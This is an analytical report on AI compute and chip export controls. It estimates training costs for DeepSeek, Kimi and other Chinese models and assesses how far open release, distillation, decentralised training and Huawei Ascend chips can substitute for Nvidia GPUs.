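The number of hours is plausible. It corresponds to 57 days on 2,048 chips, at a speed per chip well within what an H800 can do. DeepSeek openly said that its cost figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure therefore leaves out any earlier attempts that failed, and it also leaves out salaries. The final run went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version.

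The figure also covers only a share of the hardware's cost, because it is based on a rental price for the hours counted. DeepSeek would have to spend more to have such a cluster. Renting 2,048 GPUs at $2 an hour each for a whole year would cost about $36 million. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, before servers, cables and a building.

During the 5,000 hours of post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 model, and the total doesn't include the development of that model.

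Many news stories in January 2025 gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1. That September, DeepSeek published a separate figure for R1 in the journal *Nature*: 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, for only the additional training on top of V3. Together, the final runs for V3 and R1 would cost a little under $5.9 million, excluding research. DeepSeek also disclosed in the paper that it had used A100s, which the United States had restricted since October 2022, for preparatory experiments with smaller models.

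### How R1 learned to reason

R1 writes out its reasoning at length before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as on a par with that of OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this approach a few months earlier.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try each problem several times, for instance 16. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward r. The software then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

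advantage = (r − average r of the group) ÷ standard deviation of r in the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the token choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

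Other popular methods train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Using the group average instead saves memory and computation.

In its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this method directly to the pretrained V3. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, the company used more steps:

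1. Train V3 on a few thousand readable examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming.
3. Have the resulting model write several hundred thousand solutions, keep the good ones, add examples of other tasks, and train the pretrained V3 again on this collection.
4. Apply reinforcement learning once more, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

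Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempted answers. This depends heavily on memory. The H800's memory was as good as the H100's, and V3's compressed attention saved a great deal of it. The program that checks the answers needs little computing power and can run on CPUs.

### Was V3 ahead of the efficiency trend?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, is the easiest American model to compare with V3 because Meta published its training figures. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million H100-hours and performed no better than V3. At $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million, 11 times as much as V3.

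Meta trained all 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Dividing Meta's training FLOP by its GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the same speed as DeepSeek's. So DeepSeek's scheduling and 8-bit arithmetic only kept its H800s as fast as Meta's H100s, despite the heavy traffic between experts. V3 was cheaper to train because it needed less than a tenth of the FLOP. That was mainly because it has 37 billion active parameters, compared with 405 billion for Meta's model.

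Comparing V3 with Llama makes V3 look further ahead of the trend in algorithmic efficiency than it was, because Llama was an inefficient model for its date. V3 came out five months after Llama. Even if efficiency improves sixfold a year, five months would bring a gain of only about 2.1 times, far less than the gap between the two models. Meta had chosen an ordinary design for Llama over a mixture of experts because the ordinary design is easier to train reliably, and Meta had enough GPUs to train the less efficient model.

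Comparison with the best closed models is less flattering to DeepSeek, though the figures are vaguer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that the American models were 7 to 10 months older than V3. If the cost was $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper. Over 7 to 10 months, Amodei's own estimate of a fourfold gain per year would predict a model about two to three times cheaper. He also considered V3 weaker than Claude, by about a factor of two in compute, so a saving of roughly four to six times would have been normal. (Amodei's own figure was eight, because he counted a full year of progress.)

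Amodei leads a competitor and supports the export controls, so he had reasons to play down V3. His judgement that it was weaker is also hard to quantify. If we ignore that judgement, V3 cost about half as much as the trend predicts, a much smaller lead than the comparison with Llama suggests. DeepSeek was also unusual in working with such a small cluster and publishing its methods.

The chip controls may have encouraged this kind of work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little computation. But these topics mostly concern the use of finished models, and ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls and changed research priorities everywhere. V3 also drew on ideas from outside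 China that predate the controls. Google had built very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021.

### Hunyuan-Large and the H20

The H800 was barely weaker than the H100, so a model trained on the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, would be a stronger test of clever software. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes such a model, Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese internet company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated in the model's documentation that it had used H20s. The paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that better software can overcome controls based on hardware thresholds.

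They also checked Tencent's published code for clues. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia allows only on datacentre GPUs. These features are equally consistent with an H20, an A100 or an H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement.

Assuming Tencent did use H20s, the amount of training was modest. Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, and Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens:

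6 × (52 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, this run would take 10,000 H20s about six weeks. Chinese companies had around a million H20s by early 2025, so Tencent would have needed about 1% of them. About 1,500 H800s could do the same run in the same time. Using more chips makes up for the H20's lower speed, so special software isn't needed to explain how the run was done.

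Gupta and colleagues credit mixture of experts, 16-bit numbers and software that divides a model's data among many chips for China's strong models. American developers used these methods as well. A method that doubles the speed of an H20 will usually also double the speed of an H100, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Gupta and colleagues also understate that gap by putting the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance. They correctly note that the H20 has more memory than a standard H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80), a hardware advantage that makes it easier to fit a large model.

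Hunyuan-Large is better evidence about where the United States had set its export limits. The H20 was legal and had fast links and memory, and Tencent could buy as many as it could afford. The rules made a model of this size more expensive to train by requiring six or seven times as many chips, but they didn't prevent Tencent from training it.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the Kimi models

Chinese developers have kept publishing their methods since V3 but disclose less about their chips. The table gives estimates of pretraining compute based on the usual rule.

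| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 389 / 52 | 7 | 2.2 × 10^24 | H20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,040 / 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | H800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 / 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Undisclosed |

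Kimi K2 follows V3's design closely, with more experts and half as many attention heads. Doubling the heads would have improved the loss by about 1% at most but required much more compute for inference on long texts. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot trained the model on H800s. Legal sales of that chip had ended almost two years before K2 came out.

Moonshot's larger change was to the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections of its weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sizes the correction for each weight separately. The newer Muon corrects a whole block of weights together and evens out the correction so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. The model then learns more from the same text. But in a medium-sized test with Muon, some attention scores grew past 1,000, which can derail training. Moonshot responded by shrinking the relevant weights whenever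 a score went above 100, and K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

Moonshot also got more use out of its good training text by having a language model rewrite it. In one test of factual knowledge, an early version of K2 scored 23.8% after training on the same text ten times and 28.9% after training once on each of ten different rewrites.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) focuses on very long texts, where attention takes up most of the computation. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries. The most recent 128 tokens also stay available in full. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

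The saving in pretraining is less clear. V4-Flash used about three quarters of V3's compute and beat the pretrained version of V3.2, a model of the same size as V3, on 17 of 24 tests, though it did worse on several tests of mathematics and programming. This is a small reduction in compute for a year and a half of progress, partly because DeepSeek trained a small model on a great deal of text. Training this way takes more compute to reach a given level of performance, but the finished model takes less compute to run.

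DeepSeek's description of V4's pretraining omits the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours. At V3's speed per chip, V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 H800s. That estimate excludes interruptions, and V4's training was less stable than V3's. Its loss repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier saved version fixed the problem only temporarily. DeepSeek tested its new communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the speedups it reports, mostly 1.5 to 1.7 times, are for inference.

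The same work suggests that slow links are now a minor obstacle for this type of model. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second in V4-Pro without delays. At that rate, the 50 gigabytes per second between V3's servers would be enough for an H20 running at its full 8-bit speed.

Moonshot moved to a much bigger model, K3, in July 2026 and followed it with K3.1 Pro in October. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to its developer, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size running summary, so the model's memory needs grow much more slowly as the text gets longer. Another change lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model with this change needed 20% less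 training compute to match a standard one.

That article also estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, because Moonshot had not yet published the number. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion, so a calculation based on the estimate would have put K3's compute at about half its real value. The abstract doesn't state the number of training tokens or the hardware. K3 would have needed about 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as K2, or about 2 × 10^25 if it was trained on as many as V4-Pro. That would take between one and two and a half months on 10,000 H800s.

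Moonshot, which has published some of the most effective ways to save compute, puts the efficiency gain from K2 to K3 at about 2.5 times. That gain took a year and is close to the long-run rate that Epoch AI estimated for pretraining. Over the same year, the compute for each training token rose 3.2 times, so unless Moonshot used fewer tokens than for K2, additional compute contributed more to K3 than better methods did. Where these companies have named their hardware, it was Nvidia's, and their methods made thousands of GPUs more productive but did not remove the need for them.

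## Does open-source release help developers who lack chips?

DeepSeek and Moonshot give away trained models as well as methods. Anyone can download Kimi K3 without having paid for its training, so a country short of chips might hope to rely on shared work. "Open-source training" can mean publishing a model's weights, training one model jointly on scattered computers, or publishing methods and code. Only joint training supplies computing power. Published weights save other people from repeating a training run, and published methods reduce the computing needed for the next one.

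### What a downloaded model saves

The main saving is pretraining. Covenant-72B, a language model from March 2026, is a convenient example because its developers published token counts for both stages of its training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, pretrained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on selected examples, with 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and solved tasks. By the usual rule:

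pretraining: 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

fine-tuning: 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^9) ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Fine-tuning took 1.3% as much compute as pretraining. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could finish the fine-tuning in a little over three weeks, but pretraining would take them almost five years. A university department can therefore download the weights and fine-tune its own version of a model it could not have pretrained.

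But 1.3% is only enough for a fairly simple chatbot. Teaching V3 to reason took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining it, and DeepSeek put the post-training of its later V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI's chart at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer who did that much post-training on somebody else's weights would save half the total compute instead of 99%.

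Running the model takes chips too. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone occupy 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Inference takes about a third as much computation per token as training, so its total exceeds pretraining's once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For V3 that is 44 trillion tokens, or six weeks of use for a service that handles a trillion a day.

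Old weights don't help much with the next pretraining run either. A developer can continue training an existing model, as the SpikingBrain team did with one of Alibaba's, but a much larger model or a new design usually has to be trained from scratch.

Sharing models could still save Chinese developers a lot of duplicated work. If the release of DeepSeek-V3 had stopped nine other companies from training an equivalent, it would have saved about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three training runs the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In practice, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all kept pretraining their own models. Open release also can't give Chinese developers the strongest American models, because the leading American companies keep those closed.

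### Did the chip controls make Chinese developers more open?

A company without enough chips to serve the whole world can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own hardware, so export controls could plausibly encourage openness. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They counted how often developers copied repositories in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly copies of each repository related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

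Those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's region from the time of day. They counted all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and all later activity as American. If the hours are in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" activity includes the entire European working day and the morning in New York.

The dates also make the result harder to interpret. The baseline is the week before each event, and the week before 7 October 2022 was a national holiday in China, when fewer people would have been copying code. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release would have raised interest in language models even without the rule. Jin and colleagues compared these repositories with unrelated ones, which should remove some of the holiday effect but not the effect of V3. They describe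 the pattern as consistent with their explanation and don't claim to have proved the cause.

The Chinese government also supported openness before the US export controls began. It reportedly encouraged open and collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and made open source part of national digital policy in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release models openly. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing earned a company respect and helped it attract talented people. Free models publicize developers that few foreigners have heard of, and Alibaba's bring customers to its cloud business. Meta published Llama even though it had plenty of GPUs. The chip shortage probably strengthened a policy that Chinese companies already had good reasons to follow.

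Releasing a model openly can also bring free improvements. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 that other people had adapted from them. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, although picking the best of many attempts on a public test exaggerates the gain. The advantage shrank as models got bigger, so volunteers help least with large models, which are the most affected by the chip shortage.

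### Learning from models that stay closed

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download their best models, but customers can collect the models' answers. Training another model, called the student, on those answers is known as distillation. The student can learn how to set out a proof, use a tool or judge an essay, but it does not get the original model's weights or design, or knowledge that the questions didn't cover. It also has to be good enough to learn from the answers, which normally means somebody has already paid to pretrain it.

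When DeepSeek published R1, it showed that a model can learn more from a stronger model's solutions than from trial and error, while avoiding most of the computing. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model then scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when the same Alibaba model was trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. DeepSeek had a big advantage, though, because it could use R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies often show customers only a summary of how their models reached an answer. DeepSeek also warned that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

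R1's licence allows anyone to distil it, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Both have accused Chinese developers of doing so. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, called the evidence substantial. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

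The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. DeepSeek had already addressed part of it in its *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in V3's pretraining data, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Critics also pointed out that the American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

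It remains unclear how much distillation contributed, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples in its own distillation experiment, more than five times the number of exchanges attributed to it, so those exchanges alone are unlikely to explain its models. MiniMax's total is about 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

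If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, all 16 million come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text in V3's pretraining. That small share can still matter a great deal, since Covenant-72B became a usable chatbot with less than half as many tokens. Distillation can plausibly replace much of the expensive experimentation in post-training, but it cannot replace pretraining, and a developer that relies on it has to wait for someone else to build the teacher model.

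### Training one model over the internet

Joint training would help more directly if it could turn thousands of idle machines into one large cluster, but the constant exchange of data makes this difficult. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 5,000 years over typical home connections if the machines shared their corrections after every batch.

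DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each one trains alone for many steps.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference records everything that its copy learned in the round.
4. The participants average their differences and use the result to update the shared model.
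5. Everyone loads the updated model and begins another round.

In the simplest version, the update is

new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average difference,

where α sets the size of the step. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which improves the model considerably.

Exchanging results only once every 500 steps cuts traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse, but it would still leave V3's 5,000 years at ten. Lidin and colleagues therefore compressed the exchanges too. Each participant in Covenant-72B sent only the 64 most important of every 4,096 numbers, at two bits each, and saved the remainder for later rounds. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections.

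The compute overhead grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, splitting a run among eight participants wastes about a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation implies that splitting it among 10,000 would take six times as much compute as ordinary training. Each participant in DiLoCo must also hold the entire model in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs about 1.2 terabytes during training, so Lidin and colleagues expected participants to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. For V3, each participant would need about 135 H100s.

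Pluralis, a company that works on joint training, gives each machine only a few layers of the model, so no machine has to hold all of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. Machines could join or leave at any time, and the system was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s.

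The table compares the main documented runs with DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated FLOP | Share of V3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10^22 | 2% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3 × 10^22 | 1% |

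Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B was the largest distributed training run by compute when it came out. It used about 1/200 as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP run, and its scores are close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, likewise compares it with models from 2023 or 2024. Consilience shows that a high parameter count doesn't guarantee a capable model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pretraining run up to that point, but it scored 24.2% on a common four-choice knowledge test, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

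There are bigger models than these. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes joint training at the 100-billion-parameter scale, and 0G, a blockchain company, advertises a method it tested on a model with 107 billion parameters. But 0G itself distinguishes that demonstration from Covenant-72B, which people can download and use.

Joint runs still need GPUs. Covenant-72B had up to 20 participants at a time, who together used at least 160 B200s, and the B200 is too fast to qualify for the case-by-case licences that cover the H200. Consumer GPUs are more promising for China, because US rules don't restrict most of them. But the 330 machines in the Pluralis run did only about as much work as 20 H100s. At that rate, matching V3 in 40 days would take around 35,000 machines, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take more than a million. Epoch AI found that joint runs were growing about 20-fold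 a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but thought them unlikely to catch up this decade.

A large company could get more from the same techniques by linking its own datacentres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate development from volunteer projects. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that doesn't wait for slow or broken groups of chips. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the share of time they spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. A Chinese company with several medium-sized clusters could use the published method to combine them. It would have more choice about where to put its chips but would still need the same number.

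### Methods and code travel in both directions

Published research has probably helped Chinese developers more than joint training has. The American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, the optimiser used in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, in late 2024. Moonshot then worked out how to use it in very large models and published its method. DeepSeek's group-based reinforcement learning, in turn, became a standard method in the United States, where Prime Intellect applied it to an open Alibaba model using more than 800 scattered machines.

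In August 2026, Marin, an American project that began at Stanford University, started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It put its data, design and running results online during the training. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a smaller mixture-of-experts model had trained 3.6 times faster than the team's ordinary design would have. Chinese companies can use the faster design for free.

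An open-source release doesn't supply the computing power needed to repeat a training run. According to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Stanford's Marin project needs about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train its 535-billion-parameter model, and planned to do so over three months on 792 Nvidia GPUs, in 11 systems of 72. The four small models that the team trained to check its recipe used about 1% as much compute as the final run. A developer who follows the recipe can skip those tests and the earlier experiments, and saves a great deal of staff time, but still needs the compute for the final run.

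Publishing also helps American rivals, which can apply the same methods to much larger clusters. DeepSeek's software for Huawei's Ascend chips is a partial exception, because it makes a different supply of chips more useful. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt it before it runs well on other chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek's release of Ascend support for six software projects on 30 September 2026. They include TileLang, a language for writing the small programs that run on AI chips, and libraries for multiplying matrices, computing attention and sending tokens to experts. Shan and Patel see this as a trade, because Huawei needs a leading developer to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek can't buy the computing it needs.

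DeepSeek then released DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for its own customers, on 1 December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepInfer supports both Ascend 950 chips and recent Nvidia GPUs, and that DeepSeek wants to help other teams move to Chinese hardware. Small companies gain the most because they no longer have to do the low-level adaptation themselves.

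The release leaves out some important parts. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute that studies the industry, as saying that DeepSeek has not fully published its distributed cache, which stores earlier results for reuse across machines. In DeepSeek's service, an average request contains about 98,400 tokens and 97.2% of the input comes from the cache, leaving fewer than 2,800 tokens to process. A company without such a cache would process about 36 times as much input for the same requests.

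DeepInfer only runs finished models, so its effect on training is indirect. Zhong argues that moving inference to Chinese chips could free high-end chips for developing the next models. A company that uses half of its Nvidia GPUs to serve customers, for example, would double the number available for training if it moved all of that work. It would need many Ascend chips, though. DeepSeek's own measurements, reproduced in HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), imply that it takes 2.4 to 3 Huawei cards to replace one card from an unnamed competitor.

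## Can Chinese-made AI chips replace Nvidia's for training?

DeepSeek already runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Training a model is harder than running one, but some Chinese companies now train models on Chinese chips too. The food-delivery company Meituan says it pretrained a model on more than 50,000 of them, using about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Supply is the bigger problem, because Huawei can't make nearly enough chips, and its best 2025 chips contained foreign parts.

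### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is the one meant for training.

The table compares the 910C and 950DT with Nvidia's chips. The Ascend figures come mostly from Epoch AI, and the Nvidia figures from data sheets.

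| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to an H100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | about 2.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 96 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Link speed, both directions (GB/s) | 800 | 2,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

Both Ascends easily beat the H20 at arithmetic, but the H200 beats them at arithmetic and memory speed. The 910C also performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60% as well as an H100.

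Published comparisons often mix number formats. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which is roughly true only when comparing the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. At 8 bits, the 950PR is half as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's headline gap of nearly seven times between the 950 and the B300 also uses 4-bit numbers, but training mostly uses 8 or 16 bits, where the gap is about five times.

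Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second), while Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system performs about 180. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's system draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses more than twice as much energy per operation.

The next chip, the Ascend 960, should be much better. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months. It is now due in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the memory speed of Nvidia's H200, but less than half the 22 terabytes per second of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

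### Why training is harder than inference

A company can serve a model from many separate groups of chips. If one group fails, only the users it serves are affected. In training, the chips exchange results after every batch, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

Large clusters break down often, even when each chip is reliable. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes. Developers therefore save copies of the partly trained model. When a chip fails, they restart from the latest copy and lose the work done since it was saved.

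Training also depends more than inference on arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is largest. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one GB300 does the inference work of three to five Ascends but the training work of eight to ten. These figures are modelled rather than measured. The gap is wider in training because Ascends have lower utilisation and lose more time to failures and communication.

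Huawei's larger systems may reduce the communication problem. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 950s, but data travelling between distant chips will pass through shared links that can become congested. The SuperPoD's performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

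Software is the other weakness. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch calls fast, well-tested routines built with CUDA. On an Ascend, an adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a routine from CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. If CANN has no fast routine for an unusual operation, somebody has to write one. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, as a separate codebase that supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, with support varying by version.

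Experts disagree about how far behind Huawei's software is. Epoch AI says CANN is years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR in October 2026, call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Shan and Patel's evidence concerns the chip and DeepSeek's recently released Ascend code, so it doesn't show that a long training run would go smoothly. The 950 should at least be easier to program, because Huawei added hardware for the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses.

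### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's own models provided the first detailed evidence. In April 2025 the company described a 135-billion-parameter model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). It trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Every parameter is active for every token, so the run took

6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascends for a mixture-of-experts model, which is close to the 35% that DeepSeek got from its H800s. But Huawei sells the chips, and its engineers know them better than any customer does. A separate Huawei team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, set out to change the "common perception" that Ascends are unsuitable for the full training of models that handle images as well as text.

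iFlytek also says it trains its Spark language models on Ascends, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on them. Ant Group reported in 2025 that cheaper hardware had cut its training costs by about a fifth. According to press reports, the hardware included Chinese chips, but Ant also used other chips, so its result is weaker evidence.

The strongest evidence from a chip customer came on 30 June 2026, when Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says the entire training run used specialised AI chips, covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier saved version. The usual rule puts its training compute at about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model fully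 trained on Chinese-made chips. That is true by parameter count, but Pangu Ultra used slightly more compute a year earlier.

Meituan describes the run as taking "millions of accelerator-days". Even if that means only two million, each chip averaged

(1.0 × 10^25 FLOP) ÷ (2 × 10^6 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 58 trillion FLOP/s,

about a sixth of the speed DeepSeek got from each H800. Two million accelerator-days on 50,000 chips is 40 days, so Meituan could still finish in a reasonable time by using a very large number of chips.

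Meituan did not name the chip. Cunningham thinks it was the older Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said it had less memory than an H800, and the 910C has more. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others suspect the 910C, partly because of a clue pointing to 64 gigabytes per die. Both clues could fit the 910C if Meituan counted each of its two 64-gigabyte dies as an accelerator. Its 50,000 accelerators would then be 25,000 910Cs.

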